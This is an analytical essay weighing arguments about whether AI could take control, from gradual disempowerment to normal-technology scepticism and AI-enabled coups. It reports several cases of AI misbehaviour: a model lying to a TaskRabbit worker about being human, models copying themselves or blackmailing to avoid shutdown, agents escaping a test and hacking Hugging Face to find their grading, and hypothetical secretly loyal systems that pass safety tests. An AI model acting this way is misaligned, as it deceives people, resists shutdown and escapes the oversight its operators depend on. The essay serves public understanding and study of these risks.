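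The more extreme predictions do assume something like a goal. If people can no longer afford land because others have outbid them, somebody or something must be buying it. If the buyers are human owners, some people still have power. If the buyers are AI systems, the argument becomes the one Bales makes about scarce resources, which depends on the systems having broadly scoped goals.

The researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell have described how this could happen without any humanlike desire. In their "production web", automated companies deal mainly with one another because it is faster, until they form a closed loop that no longer needs human workers or customers. These companies would need an objective, such as growth, but not feelings. Defenders of the gradual disempowerment argument can therefore predict that people will lose influence without anthropomorphizing AI, but to predict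 that people will go hungry, they also need a small part of the argument about goal-pursuing systems.

Kulveit and colleagues make an anthropocentric argument, since they judge institutions by how well they satisfy human preferences. Someone who rejected that standard could accept every step of the argument and not mind the outcome.

### Why firms and states would keep delegating

People might keep delegating to AI systems even as they lost influence, because stopping would be expensive. In *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022), Whittlestone and Clarke expected commercial pressure to deploy autonomous systems, and doubted that human oversight could work when a system's decisions were too fast or too hard to understand.

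In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) base an argument about growth on this pressure. ("p(doom)" is the probability of a catastrophe such as human extinction.) They consider AI that could do every economically valuable task better than people. A firm might prefer to leave some decisions to people, but a rival without that preference could cut costs and take the firm's customers.

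How much the firm loses depends on whether the work needs both the machine and the person. Suppose the purchasing agent finds the best steel contract in one minute and a manager takes an hour to approve it. An agent ten times faster would cut the total from 61 minutes to just over 60, while removing the manager would cut it to one. In Growiec and Prettner's model, human decisions limit whole economies in the same way. As long as production requires them, long-run growth depends on technology that makes people more productive. A fully automated economy could grow roughly as fast as it added computers and robots, perhaps 20–30% a year. They conclude that explosive growth would require managers, politicians and generals to give up their decisions, and that people wouldn't pass up such an opportunity for long.

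They call this an AI takeover even when people give up the decisions voluntarily. Their case is only partly about delegation, because they also expect instrumental convergence to lead advanced systems to seek resources. In their best outcome, AI makes the decisions, shares humanity's long-term interests and corrects its goals as circumstances change, and people live well indefinitely. Kulveit and colleagues would still consider this an enormous loss if people could no longer direct resources towards ends they had chosen.

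The competition argument is most convincing where speed decides who wins, as in share trading. It is weaker where customers want a person to be responsible, as many patients do before surgery. It also assumes that no one can impose the same rule on all competitors. If the law makes every manufacturer have a person approve large contracts, no manufacturer loses business to another by complying. Such a rule is much harder to establish between countries. Kulveit and colleagues worry that if some countries hold back on AI to protect their citizens' influence, the strongest economies will be those whose citizens have the least influence.

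### How short-sighted government could make it worse

Governments might lose the ability to stop handing over control, even if they wanted to. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes how this could happen in a world with artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. The cause would be policy myopia, the tendency to deal with visible crises and neglect slow structural dangers.

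In this scenario, AI systems decide what information officials and voters see, and they promote whatever attracts attention. Officials spend their budgets responding to the latest outrage. Analysts who study long-term problems move to emergency work or leave, and after enough crises no one in government can challenge the systems' recommendations. Meanwhile, the systems keep applying the values people gave them years earlier. Human deliberation looks slow and costly compared with using the systems, so officials delegate more.

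Sahoo models this with an equation for an institution's capacity to contest AI decisions. In the main version, full delegation destroys 8% of that capacity a year and disuse another 9%. At 17% a year, about 6% would remain after 15 years. In his simulations, the point of no return comes after 15 to 20 years, or 40 to 50 with slower losses. He based the rates on studies of outsourcing and skill loss, but the results are illustrations and not forecasts. The equation assumes much of what he wants to show, because it has no term for rebuilding capacity, which can therefore only stay level or fall.

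His historical evidence is weak too. By his count, US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, without recovering after the financial crisis. He describes this as a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because the federal government spends trillions a year. Even if the dollar figures are correct, most of the decline came before advanced AI could have caused it, which would show that governments can neglect prevention without AI.

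### Whether people would put up with it

The philosopher Jedlička (2026) thinks, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens people. He argues that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technical progress while the public looks on. He also objects that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that speeds up the loss of influence.

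Public resistance could interrupt a gradual handover of control to AI. People act on what they believe is happening, whether or not they are right. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, and a widespread belief that AI will soon take everyone's job could lead to strikes and new laws before it has taken many. Workers also organise. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 for rules on the use of AI. The workers threatened today are often highly skilled, which may make them better at organising.

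Differences between countries also make a uniform worldwide loss of influence seem less likely to Jedlička. The European Union has stricter AI laws and a tradition of protecting workers, and the Chinese Communist Party can control how companies deploy AI. People who feel that a machine is limiting their freedom may rebel, while others may grow attached to AI companions and defend them. Jedlička imagines political conflict between "AI-loyalists" and "anti-AI radicals". He uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of very powerful AI provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect its development.

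This is a good criticism of how smooth the gradual scenarios are, but a weaker one of their conclusion. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They answer that companies and states would have growing incentives and means to overcome the resistance, though they also believe that people can still intervene now. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers often had little lasting effect, that past self-correction doesn't guarantee more of it when AI is cleverer than people, and that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before an upheaval interrupted them. He doesn't say when his mechanisms would be strong enough to change the outcome.

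Much may depend on when people resist. A screenwriters' strike hurts a studio only while the studio needs screenwriters. People who act while employers and governments still depend on them can win rules that outlast the dependence. If they wait until most of them are out of work, they may lack leverage despite their numbers. A period of rising wages would encourage them to wait.

### Owners, voters and changing course

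Even if nobody needed human workers, humans would still own the companies. Shareholders could collect the profits and dismiss any manager, human or artificial, who worked against them. Kulveit and colleagues accept that ownership could keep people rich but doubt that it would keep them in charge, because markets might move too fast for owners to follow. They cite Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the aristocrats lost power to other people, and someone who owns an AI company today resembles the entrepreneur more than the landowner.

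A better reply is that shares have value only while courts and police enforce property rights. Owners therefore depend on a state that might one day have little need of them. And if only a few people own the AI systems, ownership does not protect everyone else's influence.

Voters' legal power doesn't depend on their work either. Retired people earn no wages, yet politicians try hard to please them. This is evidence against the idea that states serve only people whose work they need, but it is limited because pensioners live among working people who expect to grow old themselves. No democracy has yet had an electorate made up almost entirely of people whose work it didn't need. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue, with voters keeping their formal authority but losing effective control as politicians rely on AI systems to recommend and draft laws and to explain existing ones.

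*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegating control doesn't mean losing it permanently, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who predicts permanent loss has to explain how all of these would disappear. For example, a manufacturer that keeps two experienced buyers on its staff can take purchasing back from the agent fairly easily.

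The best reply is that people might not realise they needed to act, because output and living standards could rise throughout and each act of delegation could look sensible. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes a similar point about armed forces, where small losses of control might go unnoticed until commanders had already ceded their authority. It adds that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal framework that clearly defines it. Without an agreed measure, both sides will struggle to show whether people are losing influence or regaining it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of disempowerment in chatbot use, treats structural disempowerment as more permanent and pervasive, so data on individuals can't fully settle the matter.

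Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. They also suggest tracking what fraction of major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much they spend without supervision. A steady rise in unsupervised spending would be a warning sign even in a booming economy, while a sustained fall would be some evidence that people were taking back decisions.

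## The objection that machines want nothing and the fear is projection

The argument for instrumental convergence assumes a system that already has a goal. Many scientists reject that assumption because they think machines want nothing. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the IBM engineer Arthur Samuel were already debating the issue in the journal *Science* in 1960.

### Wiener, Samuel and the will of a machine

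Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. People who held this belief often concluded that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing. Wiener thought people could probably understand any machine eventually, but he worried that a fast machine may finish its task before anyone has worked out what it is doing, when it is too late to intervene.

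His best evidence was a kind of checkers program, the best known of which was Samuel's own. Such a program reviewed past games and changed how much weight it gave to features of the board, such as how freely the pieces could move. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner could go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. A military machine that had learned from war games might win on points but sacrifice the country. Wiener compared such machines to the magic in old stories, which grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death at work. Wiener concluded that people who can't interrupt a machine had better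 be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

Samuel replied that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". Apart from rare malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that wasn't put in. The intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise had to believe in magic or regard the human will as an illusion.

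Samuel never changed his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that the technology was neither a myth nor a threat to man. In comments for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as an almost paranoid obsession that events had largely failed to justify. He added that Wiener himself had once attributed the danger to human "stupidities and shortcomings" and denied that machines had an independent will.

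Samuel was probably right that machines have no will, but this answers little of what Wiener wrote. The bottle factory in Wiener's example has no will, yet its owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel's reply works best against Wiener's comparison with slavery, in which a clever Greek slave ends up directing his Roman master, because the slave has wishes of his own and the comparison gives no reason to think a machine does.

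Samuel also concedes a lot with the phrase "subsidiary intentions," which are close to what Bostrom later called instrumental goals. If the intention to make bottles can produce a subsidiary intention to order more glass, it might produce one that the programmer would have forbidden. Samuel could feel safe because the programmer wrote the rules that led from one intention to another. Nobody writes such rules for a modern language model. Developers train it on a vast amount of text, reward some of its answers more than others, and test it to find out what it does.

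### Drives that come from evolution

Samuel mostly asserted that machines have no will, and later sceptics have tried to explain why they would lack one. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that stories of AI takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". Shermer (2017) quotes this remark with approval in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet*. Pinker suggested that AI could just as well develop "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone.

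The AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador gave the fuller evolutionary argument in 2019, in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*. They argued that intelligence is a means of getting what one wants, and that it no more creates a drive to dominate than horns do. People find it hard to separate intelligence from that drive because human ancestors acquired them together. Primates that rose in rank could get more food and more mates, so a drive for rank spread along with the intelligence needed to satisfy it. Turing Post's *Tony Zador and Yann LeCun on possibility of AI enslaving the world* notes that they also connect the drive with testosterone, which no computer produces.

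AI systems "did not pass through the crucible of natural selection", LeCun and Zador write in a passage that *The Selfish Machine* quotes, and so had no need to evolve a survival instinct. In their view, engineers can build the intelligence and choose its goals separately. The editor S. Abbas Raza took a stronger position in Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), doubting that anything less than a fully Darwinian process could give a creature purposes of its own.

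This argument refutes any forecast that assumes an AI would want to rule us just because it was more intelligent than us. It also weakens the comparison with chimpanzees, since the humans who came to control the chimpanzees' fate were themselves ambitious primates. But it doesn't weaken Bostrom's argument from instrumental convergence, which never relied on machines loving power. Bostrom agrees with LeCun and Zador that intelligence doesn't determine goals.

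An AI system might also pick up primate habits from training data written by humans, even though it has no primate ancestry. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton gives this explanation for a well-known experiment in which a language model tried to blackmail an engineer who was going to switch it off. Hinton said that nobody had trained the model to do that and that it had absorbed the behavior from text on the internet. Researchers disagree about what such experiments show, but a model could plausibly learn such behavior this way, and LeCun and Zador's argument doesn't rule that out.

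Selection could also begin to act on AI systems. Ellis Cashmore, writing in Fair Observer in 2026, points out that natural selection never required any organism to want to survive. Organisms that happened to persist and reproduce became more common, and the result looks purposeful. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, and a bug makes ten of them slow to respond to shutdown commands. Each month the company removes half of the normal copies but only a quarter of the slow ones, then replaces them by duplicating randomly chosen survivors. The ratio of slow copies to normal ones grows by half every month, and after a year more than half of the copies have the bug, even though none of them wanted to survive.

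Cashmore accepts that today's systems don't copy themselves freely or compete for resources in this way, and he thinks they probably never will in the wild. But the biologists Eörs Szathmáry and Viktor Müller and the AI researcher Luc Steels believe that evolvable AI might be dangerous long before it reaches human-level intelligence, according to Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). At present people choose which systems to copy, and they mostly keep the useful, obedient ones, much as breeders kept the friendlier dogs. The evolutionary argument is therefore fairly strong for as long as people make that choice.

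### Bodies that have to keep themselves alive

One biological argument is that wanting comes from the living body. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo explained it to Amanda Gefter for the 2026 Quanta Magazine essay *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* He belongs to the enactive school, which holds that perception, reasoning and language all arise from how a living thing keeps itself alive.

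The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela took the cell as their model. A cell's chemistry makes its parts, including the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and those parts keep the chemistry running. Maturana and Varela called this self-creation autopoiesis. In 2005 Di Paolo noticed a tension in the idea. A cell has to let matter and energy in to rebuild itself, but it has to keep its surroundings out to remain a distinct thing. So it must constantly adjust what crosses the membrane as its own state and its surroundings change. On this account, a system can care about things only if it has something to lose. Sugar is good for a bacterium, and acid may be bad for it, because the bacterium will fall apart if it gets the balance wrong.

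A language model has nothing comparable to lose, since no part of it breaks down when it produces the wrong words. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) develop this point into a set of conditions for autonomous agency and find that a language model, which they call "a library-that-talks", falls short of them. A model isn't the product of its own activity, and it doesn't generate its own norms or goals. It only partly meets the condition that an agent start and sustain its interaction with the world, because a chatbot mostly waits for a prompt.

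Training is only a weak reason to think that a model's output matters to it. When developers reward some answers and penalise others, the training process changes the model's internal numbers, so what the model produces does affect what it becomes. But the developers make those changes, and if they stopped, the model would remain intact on its disk, whereas a bacterium that stopped working to stay alive would die.

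Di Paolo can conceive of a machine that cares. He imagines a robot that loses its skills unless it uses them but overheats when it does. If asked to do a job, it might suggest waiting until tomorrow. He used to ask his students whether they really wanted an autonomous robot, since one that valued its existence would probably refuse to go to Mars. Gefter concludes that Hinton has the order wrong when he says machines will come to value survival for the sake of other goals, because survival would come first for a being that really cared.

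The biological argument is the best of the three against the claim that current models fear death or treasure their own existence. It tells us much less about what they will do. A chess program defends its queen, and its opponent has to deal with that defence, although the program cares nothing for queens. An agent with only thin agency could likewise disable an off switch because the task requires it to keep running. Gefter's conclusion holds for caring about survival and doesn't carry over to acting in ways that prolong it. (The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, defends a neighbouring claim, that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. A system could lack consciousness and still defend its queen.)

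Gradual disempowerment may even be more likely if Di Paolo is right. A robot that asked to put work off until tomorrow would be a poor replacement for the manufacturer's human buyers. A company would hand the work to a purchasing agent that wants nothing in large part because it can work all night without complaint.

Barandiaran and Almendros warn against taking too much comfort from their own conclusion. They think some critics ignore what language models can really do, for good as well as harm. These critics reason that if the models are just statistical processors, nearly all the danger comes from people who overrate them, and will go away once those people know better.

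### Fluent text and the self behind it

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks people see a self in chatbots because chatbots communicate in language. She asks Gefter to think about Sora, a system that generates videos. Nobody who orders a video worries that Sora will try to avoid being switched off or gather resources to make sure it can finish, but people do have such worries about chatbots. Until recently, only a person could fluently say "I would rather not," and the habit of hearing someone behind the words is very hard to drop, even for people who know how the software works.

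If her argument is right, a model that writes "please don't shut me down" has given us almost no evidence that it wants to keep running, because similar sentences appear in many novels and film scripts. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) urges similar caution in research on deceptive AI, which it compares with earlier attempts to teach apes language. It recommends proper control conditions, fewer anecdotes and no unwarranted talk of mental states, but it does not dismiss the risk.

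The comparison with Sora is less decisive than it seems, because Sora and an AI agent differ in more than language. Sora takes a request and returns a video. It has no bank login, and it doesn't choose a next step after seeing the result of the last one. A fairer test would be a system that acts over many steps but never uses words. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin was such a system, and its mistake was clear from its behavior. So the linguistic argument is a reason to discount what models say about themselves, but not the evidence from what they do.

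### Two famous stories and their transcripts

Gefter's essay is most useful where she checks two widely heard stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari told one of them on American television in 2024. In his version, GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, the picture puzzle websites use to keep robots out. It went to TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked a worker to solve it. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. Harari took this as proof that AI can already manipulate people.

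The Alignment Research Center ran the test, and its log in *The TaskRabbit example* shows that people supplied much of the plan. The prompt told the model that it couldn't solve captchas and that it wanted to use 2Captcha, a paid captcha-solving service. The model's task was to hire a human to open an account there. The prompt also supplied a TaskRabbit login, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it. A researcher typed and clicked for the model because the center hadn't yet built a browser tool for it.

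The worker opened the account without fuss, but the login page then presented a new captcha, and the model proposed passing it to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted this proposal and added a hint that the worker knew how to solve captchas. The center allowed such help at the time to explore abilities slightly beyond those of current models. The worker solved one puzzle. After a second appeared, the worker asked for the first time, with a laughing emoji, whether Mary was a robot. The excuse about eyesight came next but achieved nothing, because the captcha had timed out by the time the model submitted the answer.

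Gefter is right that Harari's version is badly misleading. She is less convincing when she explains the lie as a statistically likely thing for a woman named Mary Brown to say. Just before giving the excuse, the model wrote, "I should not reveal that I am a robot," a line no researcher had written for it. The published part of the prompt does not tell the model to deny being a machine, though the false name does point that way and the center withheld some of the wording. The model may well have arrived at its excuse by predicting likely text, but the worker still believed it. The log supports a smaller claim than Harari's, namely that an AI system given a job and a false identity could invent a useful lie that nobody had dictated.

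Hinton told the other story at the Royal Institution in London in July 2025. He said researchers told a chatbot they would replace it with a different version on another server, then found that it had copied itself there. He took this to mean that it really didn't want to be shut down.

Gefter compared Hinton's account with transcripts from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. In the test she describes, researchers told the model that its long-term goal was to advance renewable energy around the world, that it should achieve this at all costs, and that "nothing else matters". They then let it read an invented company email, which said the company would shut the model down because it no longer wanted to promote renewable energy. The email also showed how the model could copy itself to a new server. Hinton told Gefter that he had relied on a paragraph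 in Anthropic's report on Claude 4, so they may not have had the same test in mind.

If Hinton was referring to the Apollo test, it refutes his reading that the chatbot wanted to survive "like we do". The model had instructions to value one outcome above everything else, and someone had left it directions. The test is still a small piece of evidence for the instrumental argument, because copying itself was a step towards the model's assigned goal of promoting renewable energy, and nobody had told it to survive. But the researchers had already removed all the competing considerations that Thorstad expects to restrain a real system, so the test can't show how often a model would take such a step under ordinary instructions. Later experiments and incidents address that question more directly.

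### Coffee, survival and subgoals

Gefter asked Hinton whether Claude had a survival instinct. Hinton replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise it needs to survive to achieve the goals people gave it, and so will derive the goal of surviving even if nobody supplies it. This is a much better argument than his story because it doesn't assume that the agent has an instinct or loves life. The goal of surviving is roughly what Samuel would have called a subsidiary intention.

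When Gefter put this argument to Mitchell, Mitchell called it very old and said it rests on a mistake about intelligence. She gave the example that if she asks you for a cup of coffee, you don't try to acquire all the resources in the world and make sure nobody can stop you. She thinks people who expect this of AI have a different model in mind, and she points to science-fiction writer Ted Chiang's suggestion that the model is the large corporation.

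Mitchell's example is a sound reply to the claim that intelligence plus a goal always leads to unlimited acquisition, because intelligent people fetch coffee without trying to acquire everything they can. It does less to show what a machine would do. Friendships, fatigue and a sense of proportion restrain people, and assuming that an AI agent has equivalent restraints would also be projection.

The example also fits Hinton's argument better than either of them suggests. Someone fetching coffee does look both ways before crossing the road. They protect themselves in order to finish the errand, but they don't try to conquer the world. Hinton's reasoning supports precautions of about this size, and Mitchell's example is evidence against enormous ones.

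The two sides disagree about cases in between, such as what happens when somebody cancels the order. A person who gets a message saying "never mind" comes back, but Russell's coffee robot might ignore the message if fetching coffee were the only thing it had learned to value. Whether a real agent would act more like the person or the robot depends on its training, and neither a deduction about subgoals nor an observation about people can settle that.

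### Ruling out agency in advance

Some critics would rather dispute the framing of the debate than argue about probabilities. In October 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, the science writer Philip Ball complained in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that journalists had hardly questioned where such claims came from. He thinks the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, and that the real counter-argument is about the framing. LeCun and Zador made a related complaint in 2019 that takeover stories distract from duller but likelier risks.

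The objection is a fair criticism of a news interview in which a guest announces a 10% chance of extinction and the host can only react with shock. But a real problem can be badly framed. Whether the manufacturer's agent should hold the password to the company's bank account is a practical question, regardless of who first told frightening stories about robots.

Chan and colleagues make a more general reply to sceptics who treat machine agency as a myth. They accept the sceptics' concerns that talk of AI agency can mystify the technology, conceal the often exploited workers who make it possible, and distract from the people responsible. But they argue that if people decide AI systems cannot possibly have agency, people will never accurately recognise when they are giving up their own agency to these systems.

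They are arguing against a belief very like Samuel's, which still appears in academic work, that the humans who design a computer system control its behaviour. This is accurate for a payroll program but less accurate for a system that receives a goal without instructions for reaching it. A person using a search engine to review the research on a subject chooses each query and decides which papers to read. A more agentic system takes the subject and returns the finished review, and the user may never learn which papers it left out. The agentic system makes decisions that the search engine left to the user, and someone who is certain that both are just tools has little reason to ask which decisions those are.

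Chan and colleagues also mention a study by Paul Robinette and others in which people in an emergency followed a robot into further danger. They suggest that people trusted the robot because they credited its behaviour to capable and responsible designers. Denying that a machine has agency can therefore make people trust it more, when sceptics hope it will make them trust it less.

A sceptic could answer that nobody needs the word "agency" to keep track of this. The finance director can count how many orders the purchasing agent placed last month, and how many of them a person read, while still believing it is a glorified spreadsheet. That seems right, so the reply applies only to sceptics who treat the absence of wants as a reason not to keep track. Mitchell isn't one of them. She told Gefter that one of her two biggest concerns is people trusting AI systems with things they shouldn't, and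 that such a system with access to your bank account could have catastrophic effects even if it is only role-playing.

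## The view that the people and firms behind AI hold the power

People and firms own, deploy and profit from every AI system, so some critics think the question "will AI take control?" is about the wrong party. According to *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, contrasting humans with machines obscures who has power over whom.

Suppose the manufacturer's purchasing agent keeps paying one steel mill more than another, and an investigation finds that the vendor who configured the agent takes a commission from that mill. The vendor has taken control of purchasing, and the manufacturer could sue it. Few people would say that the machine had taken control. An investigator who asked only about the agent's goals might never have looked at the vendor's contracts.

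### Capability and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed this view furthest. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They reject the idea that AI is an agent in determining its own future.

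They think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, how well a system performs tasks, with power, the ability to change one's environment. A chess program can beat every grandmaster and still be unable to change anything outside the game. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they use this distinction to argue against the idea that "superintelligent" AI would make human labour superfluous. They expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

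A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that many limits on a system's power lie outside the system, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. If the purchasing agent became ten times better at forecasting, it could still spend only $10,000 a week, because the bank enforces that limit. The guide also argues that people owe their abilities mostly to their tools, which now include AI. This is a decent reply to the comparison with chimpanzees, because chimpanzees could not use human brains to keep up with humans.

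The distinction between capability and power is less reassuring when a system can use its capability to get power. An agent that is very good at finding flaws in software might find one in a bank's software and use it to get money.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to change society slowly, over decades. Researchers must first invent a method, then companies must build products with it, users must learn to use them, and organisations and laws must adapt. The last stage can take a very long time. For example, air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the 20th century, although the drawbacks are obvious. At each stage, regulators, employers and courts can decide what a system may do.

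Radiology seems to fit this view. Hinton once said people should stop training radiologists, a prediction he has since withdrawn. According to Prospect, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than it did when he said it. This is good evidence that a capable system doesn't automatically replace people. It is weaker evidence that people keep effective control, since the radiologists might just approve whatever the software suggests.

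*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, disputes the slow timetable. It also disputes the claim that people can contain the risks by controlling AI systems from outside, without making the systems' own goals safe.

### What changed after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents got out of a closed environment during a hacking test. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools, to find out how OpenAI was grading them. This was awkward for the normal-technology view, because the 2025 guide had said that the risks of AI arise when it is deployed, and OpenAI was still testing these agents.

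Kapoor and Narayanan responded in September with *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*. They admit they paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also admit they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking because they had underplayed how uneven its abilities are.

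Their response relies on a distinction between alignment and control. Alignment changes the AI system itself, for example by training the purchasing agent not to overspend. Control restricts it from outside, as the bank's spending limit does. In 2025 they wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They now say control is not a solved problem. They think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but that keeping up with more capable agents will require research, better tools and companies organised to use them. They still expect an extra dollar to do more good spent on control than on alignment.

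This is a real change, though they keep most of their original position. They point out that the agents' behaviour became public while it was still far from causing serious harm, and that the agents were bad at covering their tracks. They think this supports their expectation that AI's dangers will grow continuously, giving people time to react. The evidence is somewhat one-sided, because it leaves out any break-ins that agents managed to hide.

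### Blaming the algorithm

Describing an outcome as something a machine did can hide the human decisions behind it. In 2020 the British government cancelled school exams because of the pandemic. England's exam regulator, Ofqual, awarded A-level grades using a formula that relied heavily on each school's past results, and almost 40% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. After protests, the government went back to the teachers' grades. The prime minister, Boris Johnson, then told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

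The formula worked as intended. Ministers had wanted grades to stay broadly in line with earlier years, and officials chose a formula that would achieve this. The ministers' aim and the officials' choice of formula explain why a good pupil at a weak school could lose a university place.

The attack on Hugging Face is a harder case than the formula, which nobody could seriously think had any agency. According to NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, OpenAI said two of its most capable models were responsible. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects in AI Now Institute's *what really happened when openai bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that attributing autonomy or intent to the models lets OpenAI escape responsibility while making its products look extremely powerful. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) likewise calls "rogue" an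 unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures many important issues.

There were certainly human decisions that could be hidden. Foreign Policy's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off the safety filters that would have stopped the models from hacking. Some of the tasks were also effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

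But a company can be responsible for an attack that its agents devised themselves. Chan and colleagues compare AI systems to employees. A court can hold an employer liable for carelessly hiring someone who then causes harm, even though the employee chose how to act. If anything, employers need to hire carefully because employees can make choices. Chan and colleagues add that blaming an individual developer can also hide the commercial pressure and company culture that the developer worked under.

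They also cite a survey by Sullivan and Fosso Wamba in which people judging fictional AI robots mostly held the developers morally responsible. This suggests that describing a machine as acting doesn't have to mislead the public. The evidence is limited, though, because no company was offering the respondents a different account of who was responsible.

So the responsibility argument is a good reason to ask who built the test and who removed the filters. But it doesn't show that the agents lacked thin agency, and an engineer trying to prevent the next break-in would need to know what the agents were likely to try.

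### How a few people could use AI to seize power

The journalist Carl Franzen is less worried that AI will kill everyone than that people will use it to oppress and kill one another. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he argues that any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would be intelligent enough to value it. This argument is weak, and neither Bostrom nor LeCun would accept it, since both think intelligence doesn't determine goals. But the danger of people misusing AI doesn't depend on what AI values.

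Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analysed the most extreme form of that danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Nobody has ever seized a country alone, because soldiers have to obey the plotters and officials have to keep the ministries running. During the attempted Moscow coup of August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days.

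Plotters also need their accomplices to keep quiet. Suppose a general must bring 200 officers into a plot, and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is about 13%. If AI systems could do most of the officers' work and the general needed only ten accomplices, that chance would rise to about 90%.

Davidson and colleagues describe several ways in which AI could have this effect. A head of state or a military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The head of an AI company could secretly train systems to be loyal to him or her. Those systems would pass every safety test and reveal the loyalty only after an army had deployed them. They could also pass the loyalty on to any later systems they helped to build. A few insiders might also keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, hacking and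 weapons design while everyone else had only weaker ones.

The danger resembles gradual disempowerment, except that in a coup somebody intends the result.

This view also treats obedient AI as a danger, whereas the usual worry is that AI will disobey. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion partly by whether the operators of a superintelligent system could keep it under control. Experts who expect the first country with such a system to dominate the rest think its operators could control it, while those who expect human extinction think they couldn't. AI that reliably obeys its owner would reduce the risk of a takeover by AI, but it would also give a would-be dictator the means to take power.

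Kapoor and Narayanan accept that neither alignment nor control helps against malicious users. They rely instead on resilience, meaning defences spread across society. Slow adoption would also help, because parliament would have time to notice if an army took 20 years to automate. But slow adoption would do little to stop insiders who had sole access to a powerful hacking system. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves pointed out in May 2026, in a newsletter named after their essay, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI.

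Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, enforcing rules against misuse, and giving several parties access to the most advanced AI. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that a plotter would have to corrupt more than one. However, wider access gives more people the chance to misuse the same system. Kapoor and Narayanan are wary of the opposite policy, restricting who can have dangerous models. They expect such restrictions to erode because AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to the hard-to-get enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require.

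Nobody has yet carried out a coup like this, and the full version requires AI that can replace most soldiers and officials. The argument is still one of the stronger ones in this debate, because many people in history have wanted power, so the premise that someone would want it needs no further proof.

### Firms as agents without feelings

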